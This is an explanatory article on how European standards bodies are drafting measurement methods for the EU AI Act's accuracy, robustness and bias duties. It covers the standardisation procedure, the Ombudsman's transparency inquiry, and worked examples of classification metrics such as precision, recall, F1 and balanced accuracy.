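# How European standards turn the AI Act's duties on accuracy, robustness and bias into measurements

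## What the AI Act requires and what it leaves to standards

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in robotic surgery. Providers, the organisations that put such systems on the market, must make them accurate and robust and check the data behind them for bias. The Act does not specify how accurate or robust a system must be, and it sets no limit on error rates or on gaps between groups of people. European standards bodies are writing standards that will supply methods of measurement, and providers who follow them can gain a legal advantage.

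### Which systems, and whose duty

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk for AI systems. A few practices, such as social scoring, are banned. Most systems pose little risk or none. High-risk systems are legal but must meet a set of requirements before they reach the market.

Under Article 6 of the Act, whose current wording appears in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product or is one itself. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The uses listed under essential services, for example, include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance,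 but not the detection of financial fraud. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by one of these laws and must pass a third-party assessment.

A system in an Annex III area is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement itself and must document it before the system goes on the market. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

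The provider of an AI system has most of the duties under the Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a credit-scoring model for its own use is therefore a provider. An organisation that only uses somebody else's system is a "deployer" and has lighter duties.

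The Act also defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use for which the provider intends it, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts from that description. Measurement does too, because the Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. The provider therefore writes the description against which others will judge its product. It is not entirely free in doing so, because advertising counts as part of the description and the provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

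### The duties in Articles 9, 10 and 15

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs through the whole life of the product. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and bring the remaining risk down to a level "judged to be acceptable". The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026, requires testing before the system reaches the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". Fixing the metrics in advance keeps a provider from running the tests first and then picking whichever measure gives the best result. The article does not specify who sets the metrics or how high the thresholds should be.

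The AI Act's duty on bias is in Article 10, which deals with data. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and must suit the place and setting in which the system will work. The article does not require equal error rates for men and women, or any other particular relation between groups. The required examination also applies to data sets, although people are affected by the system's outputs, such as the rejection of an application.

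Detecting bias often requires knowing who belongs to which group, but data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnic origin or health. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the permission to use such data from Article 10 into a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may process it where strictly necessary to find and correct bias and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. The amendment extended this permission, with the same safeguards, to deployers and to providers of other AI systems.

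*Article 15* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. Buyers will therefore see an accuracy figure, but the Act does not prescribe what it should be.

For robustness, the Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. This sounds stricter than the earlier term "appropriate", and the text does not reconcile the two. Backup or fail-safe plans can count towards resilience. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, including inputs crafted to make a model err. If a system goes on learning after sale, the provider must also eliminate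 or reduce the risk that biased outputs return as inputs and influence later decisions. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which earlier research had largely overlooked.

The Act does not define accuracy, robustness or bias. Article 15 instructs the Commission to "encourage" benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking bodies, but sets no deadline and gives the results no legal effect.

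### What a measurement consists of

A metric is a defined calculation that turns a system's behaviour on testing data into a number. A threshold is the value the metric must reach for the system to count as good enough. The Act distinguishes training data, used to fit the system's parameters, from validation data, used to tune it, and testing data, used to evaluate it independently before it goes on sale. Testing data are kept separate because a system can do very well on examples used to develop it and badly on new ones.

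Many high-risk systems give, or end in, a yes/no answer. Take an invented example: a tool reads 1,000 job applications and recommends some of the applicants for interview. The test data label 100 applicants as suitable and 900 as unsuitable. Each verdict has one of four outcomes:

| | Tool recommends an interview | Tool rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant labelled suitable | True positive: 80 | False negative: 20 |
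| Applicant labelled unsuitable | False positive: 90 | True negative: 810 |

"Positive" here means only that the system's output was "yes". A positive from a tool that looks for tumours is bad news. The two kinds of error also affect different people. In recruitment, a false negative means a suitable applicant misses an interview, while a false positive takes up some of the recruiter's time.

Different metrics combine these four counts differently. One metric is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 890 out of 1,000, or 89%. Another is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool finds, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. If the threshold is 85%, the tool passes on the first metric and fails on the second. An "appropriate level" of accuracy therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses both a metric and a threshold. Many measures of bias use the same table, drawn up separately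 for women and men or for younger and older applicants.

There is also a gap between the score and what the law is meant to ensure. Someone labelled those 100 applicants as suitable, and the labels may well come from past recruiters' decisions. In that case the score measures agreement with the recruiters, including any prejudices they had. It is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the property of interest. Article 10 touches on this problem by requiring data governance to cover the assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A provider who takes that seriously has to write down why past hiring decisions are a fair substitute for suitability. The article gives no test for whether the reason is good enough.

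### The law states the result, standards describe the method

This openness is normal in EU product law. According to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints against EU institutions, the "New Approach" has since 1985 confined legislation to "essential requirements" and left technical detail to European harmonised standards. An essential requirement states the result that a product must reach. A harmonised standard, which a European standards body drafts at the Commission's request, describes a way of reaching it. Legislators therefore don't have to amend the law whenever engineers find a better test.

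CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, are drafting the standards for high-risk AI through their joint committee JTC 21, set up in June 2021. The committee's experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. ISO and IEC are the corresponding worldwide organisations. Their joint subcommittee SC 42 writes international AI standards, which CEN and CENELEC may adopt whole or refer to in their own.

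Adopting an international standard is not always suitable. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, observes in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the people whom the system affects. A risk to a company's goals and a risk to an applicant's rights can call for different tests. The Commission gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It says the standard's aims and definitions do not match the quality management that the Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard.

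Providers do not have to follow a harmonised standard, but *Article 40* gives them an incentive to do so. Once the EU has cited a standard by publishing its reference in the Official Journal, a high-risk system that conforms to it has a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that an authority that doubts the system then has to disprove conformity. A provider that chooses its own method may be just as compliant, but has to justify that method itself. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessor if they apply harmonised standards. The amended Act allows this only if they have also applied standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all of the Act's own requirements for high-risk systems.

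The presumption of conformity holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", so conformity with a standard on accuracy creates no presumption about bias. An annex to each cited standard shows which clauses cover which of the law's requirements. Authorities can also rebut the presumption, and may find that a system falls short of the law even if its provider has met every clause.

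The standards may not supply most of the numbers that the Act leaves out. The JRC warned that it may be impossible to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and it made a similar point about how to measure robustness. A single standard would have to cover both a border-control system and an exam grader, and an error rate that is tolerable in one could be unacceptable in the other. The JRC saw the main task as setting general criteria for choosing metrics and thresholds, and for the evidence that the choice suits the system. Standards for particular technologies, such as computer vision, can then add detail. Under this plan, the legislator leaves it to the standards committee to decide how well a system must perform, and the committee leaves much of that decision to the provider, subject to the general criteria.

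### When the duties begin

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. By 2026 most of the standards and many of the national enforcement authorities were still not in place, and the European Union gave both as reasons for postponement. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. By October 2026, only one of the requested standards had been published, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. Article 40 was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026, so a cited standard could carry a presumption of conformity before the duties begin.

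The 2026 amendments removed machinery from the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until that regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those cited under the AI Act.

If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. For systems intended for use by public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2031 that its provider never had to test against Article 15.

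## How a legal duty becomes a clause in a standard

Private organisations write harmonised standards, but the Commission orders them at the start and cites them at the end. For the AI Act, the path runs as follows:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request.
2. Experts in JTC 21 draft a text.
3. Commission officials check the draft against the Act.
4. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft, at a stage known as the enquiry.
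5. They vote on the revised text, in the formal vote.
6. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
7. The Commission makes a final assessment and cites the standard in the Official Journal.

By October 2026, one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, had completed this process. The standards on accuracy, robustness and bias were still drafts.

### What the Commission ordered

The European Commission's current request is the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025) 3871. It replaced a request from May 2023, which the Commission sent before the Act's wording was final. The current request covers ten subjects: risk management, datasets, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system complies). Bias falls under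 datasets, because the Act's duty to look for bias is in Article 10.

Under Annex II of the request, the standards on all ten subjects must specify the Act's requirements in enough detail to ensure compliance. "Where applicable", they must also include testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods of assessment. Two assessors who apply the same clause to the same system should then reach the same verdict. A clause requiring systems to be "sufficiently accurate" would not meet these rules because it only rewords the law. But the annex also allows standards to specify a process or a method, so a standard can satisfy the request by setting out how providers must choose a threshold, without stating one.

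Under the request, standards must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their accuracy metrics and levels. The standards themselves must establish metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified". The request defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was built for, and "statistical accuracy" is only one of several possible metrics for it. Getting 89% of its verdicts right therefore does not by itself show that a recruitment tool is accurate in the Commission's sense. On robustness, the request does little more than refer to the relevant paragraph of Article 15.

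Two other general rules affect which measurements a standard can include. Standards must reflect the "state of the art", which the request takes to mean accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research. A test proposed last year may therefore have to wait until it is accepted, even if it is better than the established one. Standards must also give manufacturers at least a range of technical options to choose from, because no committee can foresee every intended purpose.

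CEN and CENELEC had until 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the date of the request, to deliver the harmonised standards, but none was ready by then. The two organisations had already reported serious delays to the Commission in September 2024. The request expires on 28 February 2027, and any standard unfinished by then will probably need a new or extended request. The Commission has already replaced the request once, partly to set a later deadline.

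### How EN 18286 got through

JTC 21 divides its drafting among working groups. One handles quality and risk management, another bias and datasets, and a third accuracy and robustness. European Commission officials attend as non-voting observers. In a February 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission counted seven of them, five from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice. They explain the law to the experts and try to catch problems early, but they do not write the text. The Commission considers the technical content the standards bodies' responsibility, so long as it matches the legal requirements.

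In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every existing draft. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The officials used a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed for harmonised standards in general, and the Commission will use it again before it cites a standard. Under the checklist, a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. Its requirements should also concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. EN 18286 fits that last criterion poorly, since it has clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence". The drafters had little choice, because the standard serves Article 17 of the Act, which regulates how a provider organises itself.

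The draft, then called prEN 18286, went out for enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. Anyone interested can read and comment on a draft at this stage. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* adds that 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, including the European Network of Equality Bodies, could also comment.

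The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the draft standard prEN 18286 failed to win approval in the enquiry that closed at the end of January 2026. A draft needs the support of enough national members, and those members must also represent enough of the population. prEN 18286 met neither requirement, and it drew 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed an answer to each comment, and the committee set aside five days in London in early March for members who wanted an answer reconsidered.

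After another Commission review, the revised text went to the formal vote. CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 11 June 2026 as the date the vote closed. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard on 12 July. At the end of that month, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that the citation followed on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

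Members of CEN and CENELEC must give a European standard the status of a national standard without changing it. The members come from 34 countries, including seven outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye.

### What the citation covers

Annex Z records which legal requirements a standard covers. Under the request, it must link the standard's clauses and sub-clauses to provisions of the Act and distinguish the clauses a provider needs for compliance from the rest. It must also list any relevant requirements the standard omits or covers only in part. If the standard defines a term differently from the Act, the annex must point out the difference and state that the Act's definition prevails.

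In EN 18286 this is Annex ZA. The clause headings in the CEN enquiry draft make the link to the law fairly easy to see:

| What Article 17 requires of a provider | Clause in the enquiry draft |
|---|---|
| A strategy for regulatory compliance | 4.4 |
| Procedures for testing and validation | 8.4 |
| Data management | 8.5 |
| Monitoring after the system is on the market | 9.4 |
| Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 |

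The row on testing comes closest to measurement, but Clause 8.4 concerns the provider's procedures for verification and validation. A system can go through those procedures, with exemplary records kept under EN 18286, and still not be accurate enough under Article 15. The request bars a standard from claiming to cover a legal requirement that another standard covers, and a separate annex of the draft describes how EN 18286 relates to the other harmonised standards.

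A standard can cover a topic without giving any presumption of conformity on it, and announcements can blur this distinction. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), which presents the view of the European consumer organisation ANEC, describes the standard as also addressing risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. A quality management system does touch on all of those, but a provider who wants to know what it may rely on in a dispute has to check Annex ZA.

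The request also requires drafters to avoid chains of references, in which one standard refers to a second and the second to a third. A chain makes it hard to tell what a provider has promised to do. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 avoided this by not requiring compliance with any other standard.

### Where the drafts on measurement stand

The draft on accuracy and robustness has changed number. In February 2026 it was prEN 18229-2, the second part of the AI trustworthiness framework. In mid-2026 JTC 21 split the subjects up, and accuracy and robustness became Parts 4 and 5. The number 18229-2 now refers to the part on transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, shows this change but lists only Parts 1 to 3, not yet the two new ones.

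| Draft | Subject | Latest dated status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In enquiry until the end of July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | February 2026: joint text with robustness due to go to the Commission before enquiry; separate part since mid-2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | As for accuracy |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision systems | July 2026: under development |
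| prEN 18283 | Bias | March 2026: working draft circulated; July 2026: under development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | July 2026: under development |

The draft standard on risk management is the furthest along. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* gives the date of that draft's enquiry and reports that ETUC proposed extra guidance on mitigating bias for prEN 18283. According to ETUC, the committee had meant to send the drafts on bias and datasets to the Commission by 15 June 2026.

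The bias draft, prEN 18283, goes beyond the examination of data that Article 10 requires by covering bias from the design of the algorithm, which can treat groups differently even when the data are sound. It excludes bias that the provider or deployer intends. The draft on datasets, prEN 18284, defines metrics for properties such as representativeness and completeness, which Article 10 mentions but does not define.

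EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation, which is a rough guide to how long the remaining steps may take. At the same speed, a draft that entered its enquiry on 1 January 2027 would be cited in mid-December 2027, about two weeks after the duties for Annex III systems begin. This estimate rests on a single case. Another draft could move faster, because EN 18286 lost time to a failed enquiry. A draft on bias could also move more slowly, because standards bodies are familiar with quality management, which EN 18286 covers, but not with measuring the bias of an AI system.

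### The decision to allow a shortcut

CEN and CENELEC knew by the autumn of 2025 that the ordinary procedure would be too slow. Their technical boards met from 14 to 16 October and adopted measures meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. First, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive for information and final comments. Second, a draft that passed its enquiry could skip the formal vote.

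Skipping the vote means that a flaw found during the enquiry can remain in the published standard. In the ordinary procedure, the committee answers the comments from the enquiry and members vote on the result. Under the shortcut, the comments wait for the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 is to start work on immediately after publication. Suppose an expert points out during the enquiry that a robustness test is too easy to pass. If the draft still gets enough votes at that stage, CEN and CENELEC can publish it with the weak test. If the Commission then cites that text, providers could rely on the test until a corrected version replaces it. The remaining safeguard is the Commission's own assessment. It might catch the flaw, but officials would have to notice the problem themselves or agree with the expert.

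The draft of EN 18286 failed its enquiry vote, so the committee had to work through all 1,288 comments before members voted again. If the draft had narrowly passed, the committee could have left those comments for a second edition.

CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders. This preserves access, but commenting gives them less influence than a seat in the group that writes the text, because comments arrive when the text is nearly final and nobody has to act on them before publication.

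### When an international text will do

JTC 21 sometimes builds on existing international standards. By Portail Qualité's count, its international counterpart, SC 42, had 44 published standards and another 48 in development in July 2026, compared with 18 and 35 for JTC 21. SC 42's work includes texts on the robustness of neural networks and the treatment of unwanted bias, and a standard in preparation on measuring classifier performance. Adopting these would save years and spare companies that sell worldwide from testing the same system in two ways.

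The European Commission allows a harmonised standard to be based wholly or partly on an ISO or IEC text only if that text is compatible with the purpose and approach of the Act, including its definitions, its objectives and the values of the Union. In practice, JTC 21 has taken different routes for different subjects.

For record-keeping, JTC 21 is developing ISO/IEC 24970 in parallel with SC 42, which leads the work. ETUC expects the result to support at least part of Article 12, the Act's duty to keep logs, if the Commission's assessment is favourable. For quality management, JTC 21 wrote its own text. It also proposed adopting the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 directly as a European standard, with an enquiry that ran until 12 February 2026, but it does not intend to have that text harmonised under the Act. A company may therefore be certified to a European AI standard that gives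 it no presumption of conformity.

When the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, it cited "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk. This fits the JRC's objection that international AI standards protect organisations instead of the people affected. The difference matters for the invented recruitment tool from the previous section, which wrongly rejected 20 of 100 suitable applicants. An employer with five posts to fill hardly notices the loss, because it can still choose from the other 80. A risk assessment based on the employer's goals could therefore reasonably rank the 20 rejections among the lowest risks. The request defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it counts harm to fundamental rights, so the rejections rank higher under its definition.

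The objection is strongest against standards on management and risk, where the central question is whose losses count. It is weaker against a formula. If a tool finds 80% of suitable applicants, that figure is the same under either view of risk, and so is the event recorded in a log entry. But choosing that share as the metric and setting how high it must be both depend on whose losses count. An international method of calculation could therefore be useful in a European standard that makes those choices separately.

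JTC 21 borrows freely from ISO even in the texts it writes itself. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 takes many of its definitions from ISO's drafting rules, some with changes. Two annexes match the draft's clauses to those of ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already follows either standard can see what it can reuse.

### Who writes the texts and who may read them

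In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees the drafting of these standards. It argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting and that the public cannot find out who the experts work for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and give the public access to minutes and working documents. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025.

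The complaint drew on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction*, in 2016, the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and described the Commission's duty to monitor their development. Standards bodies hold copyright in their standards and sell them through their national members. In *Public.Resource.Org* (case C-588/21 P), on 5 March 2024, the Court held that the Commission was wrong to refuse to release four harmonised standards, because an overriding public interest justified disclosure. People can now read eligible standards on platforms run by national standards bodies and on a Commission portal, according to a presentation by the Council of the EU.

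The dispute over AI concerns the stage before that. The European Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited, so the judgment does not apply to drafts, let alone to agendas and minutes. It said releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, so it had to refuse access. It also said it held no documents showing who employs the experts. The committee's internal platform names only the national body that appointed each expert.

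The Commission cited a spring 2025 survey as showing that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. The response rate was good, with 146 of 195 eligible participants replying, but ETUC cautions that the sample may not be representative. The category of "independents" also doesn't show who pays these experts, which the complainant wanted consultants to disclose. The Commission added that industry has a proper place in the work because it has the technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards.

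EU law also provides for four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standardisation, and the EU helps to fund them. Small Business Standards chairs the working group on quality and risk management, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. But the funding is modest. ETUC receives about €366,000 a year on average for all its standardisation work, including AI.

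When CEN-CENELEC announced the acceleration measures in October 2025, it said that JTC 21 had brought together the widest range of participants ever to work on AI standards in Europe, and cited its task group's workshops, surveys and newsletters. However, its rules restrict what participants can share. Working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the drafting, and a participant who uses unminuted information from a meeting may not reveal another participant's identity or employer without consent.

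The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied with the Commission's legal argument that the Court's judgment excluded agendas, minutes and lists of participants. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had ruled only on finished and approved standards and had taken no position on these other documents.

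In her decision of 25 November 2026 (case 1974/2025/MIK), announced two days later, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews the substance of the standards before approving them, and is working to involve more of civil society. She was less satisfied with openness. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for improvement, and the decision encourages the Commission to use its means to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent. These are suggestions, so the confidentiality rules of CEN and CENELEC remain in force unless the two organisations change them. A job applicant can invoke the Court's judgment to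 read EN 18286, now that the Commission has cited it, but has to wait for the enquiry to read the draft that will say how to measure a recruitment tool's accuracy.

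## How accuracy is measured

The European Commission's standardisation request uses "accuracy" to mean a system's capability to do its intended job, not just the share of its outputs that are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) read Article 15 of the Act the same way in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*

A provider must choose its metrics before it can declare a level of accuracy. Annex IV of the Act, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires the provider to explain why those metrics suit the system. The documentation must also state the accuracy the provider expects overall and for specific groups of people.

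### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Tests of systems that answer yes or no often use four metrics. All four are calculated here from the counts for the invented recruitment tool: 80 true positives (TP), 20 false negatives (FN), 90 false positives (FP) and 810 true negatives (TN).

| Metric | Formula | Recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 890 / 1,000 = 89% |
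| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 170 = 47% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 59% |

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right. At 47% precision, more than half of the people the tool recommends are labelled "unsuitable". Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real positives that the system finds.

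Raising either precision or recall usually lowers the other. A tool that recommends everybody has a recall of 100%, but its precision is only 10%, the share of suitable applicants in the pool. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower value. For this tool, the ordinary average would be 55%, while F1 is 18%.

F1 also simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The formula leaves out true negatives, so the 810 applicants whom the tool correctly rejects have no effect on the score. Leaving them out is sensible if correct rejections are easy and plentiful, but less so if rejecting the right people is a large part of the tool's purpose.

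### Why a useless melanoma detector can score 99.8%

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use the detection of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as their example throughout. They begin with an app whose makers claim "99.8% accuracy". Because melanoma is so rare, a program that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population.

Suppose 200 people out of 100,000 have melanoma. A program that always answers "no" is right about the other 99,800, so its accuracy is 99.8%. A real detector with a sensitivity of 90% finds 180 of the 200 cases. If its specificity is 95%, it correctly clears 95% of the people without melanoma, which is 94,810 people, and raises false alarms for the other 4,990.

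| | Always "no" | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| False alarms | 0 | 4,990 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 94.99% |
| Precision | undefined (0 / 0) | 3.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 92.5% |

The useless program's accuracy is almost five percentage points higher. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks the two programs correctly because it gives the 200 people with melanoma as much weight as the 99,800 without it. However, it does not show that only about one alarm in 29 is a melanoma, which precision does. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether an alarm leads to a second look by a dermatologist, which is a fairly small burden, or to surgery, which is a much larger one.

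The news headline about the app says 99.8% "in ruling out cancer". That wording suggests another metric, the share of "no" answers that are right, and the program that always answers "no" would score 99.8% on it too.

The same difficulty arises wherever the cases that matter are rare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention fraud, reoffending and safety components that seldom need to intervene.

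### Choosing metrics and balancing them

According to the study, a provider makes four decisions that are partly technical and partly about values: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score to accept. The choice of metric depends on how much each kind of error matters. Accuracy gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm the same weight, so a developer who uses it is judging, perhaps without noticing, that the two errors matter equally.

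One alternative is to weight the errors explicitly. Suppose one missed melanoma is as bad as U false alarms. Accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, which means setting U at 1. In the example above, the program that always answers "no" has a weighted error of 200U, and the detector has a weighted error of 20U + 4,990. The detector is better once U exceeds 4,990 / 180, or about 28.

Many people would consider a missed cancer far worse than 28 unnecessary appointments, though a health service short of dermatologists still has to provide all 4,990 of them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out the deeper objection that any value of U assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists dispute. The objection has force, but any choice between the two systems implies that U is above or below 28, even if the documentation leaves U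 out.

ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, an international report on testing AI-based systems, calls for a justification of the chosen metrics in terms of risk. According to the study, however, neither the Act nor the existing technical standards prescribe which metric to use in a given setting or what form the justification should take.

A provider that uses several metrics must then decide whether to merge them. The F-score can be tilted towards precision or recall through a parameter, β:

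Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, this is F1. With β = 2, recall has a weight of 4/5 in the harmonic mean and precision 1/5, so recall has four times the weight of precision, although practitioners often describe this setting as treating recall as twice as important. The recruitment tool scores 51% with β = 0.5, 59% with β = 1 and 70% with β = 2, although its verdicts are the same each time. An outside auditor who sees only one of these figures would find it hard to work out how precision and recall were weighted.

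Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that a weighted sum is easier to interpret, and that separate figures for each metric are more transparent still. Separate figures are also more practical, because readers can calculate F1 from precision and recall but can't work out those two figures from F1 alone. Annex IV requires separate accuracy figures for groups of people. It doesn't explicitly require them for each metric, but the authors suggest that the same reasoning may apply. The provider still has to decide on priorities when it sets a pass mark for each metric.

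Many systems produce a score rather than a yes-or-no answer, and the user or provider chooses the cut-off above which a score counts as "yes". Developers of these systems often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. It can make a system look better than it is when a condition is very rare, because wrongly flagging even a small fraction of a huge healthy population produces thousands of false alarms.

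### What the computer vision draft prescribes

A standard could take some of these decisions away from providers. The most concrete text so far is prEN 18281, CEN's draft *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems*, which entered enquiry on 19 March 2026. Computer vision software interprets images or video, so the draft's methods could apply to a melanoma detector or a camera that tracks pedestrians.

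Clause 6 of the 56-page draft defines about forty metrics, most with a formula. Clause 7 assigns metrics to the tasks that vision systems perform, and Clause 8 covers resources such as test data. A companion draft, prEN 18288, describes the tasks.

CEN organises the text by task because no metric suits every system. A system that detects objects succeeds if it finds what is in a picture and where. One that generates pictures succeeds if they are realistic and varied, and there is no single correct picture to compare them with. The draft's explanations of its metrics give an idea of the range:

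| Task | Example of a metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying objects | F1 | Balance of precision and recall |
| Detecting objects | F1, after matching predicted boxes to real ones | The same, but only for objects in roughly the right place |
| Tracking several objects | IDF1 | How consistently the system keeps each object's identity |
| Reconstructing a 3D shape | Chamfer distance | Average squared distance between nearest points on the two shapes |
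| Generating images | Fréchet Inception Distance | Difference between the generated and real images as groups |

Metrics for the same task can give different weight to the same error. The Hausdorff distance compares two outlines, such as a tumour's edge as drawn by a doctor and by a system, and reports the greatest distance from a point on either outline to the other outline, so one stray point can make the score much worse. The Dice coefficient measures how much the two areas overlap and would barely change. The stray point might matter more to a surgeon who relies on the outline than to a researcher who wants the tumour's volume.

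In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The draft has three general requirements for metrics. First, their calculation must be fully reproducible. Second, software must guard against undefined results. For example, calculating precision for a program that never answers "yes" means dividing zero by zero. Third, if a metric is sensitive to unbalanced data, testers must use balanced accuracy, macro-averaging (a plain average of the scores for each class), "weighted variants" or another established remedy.

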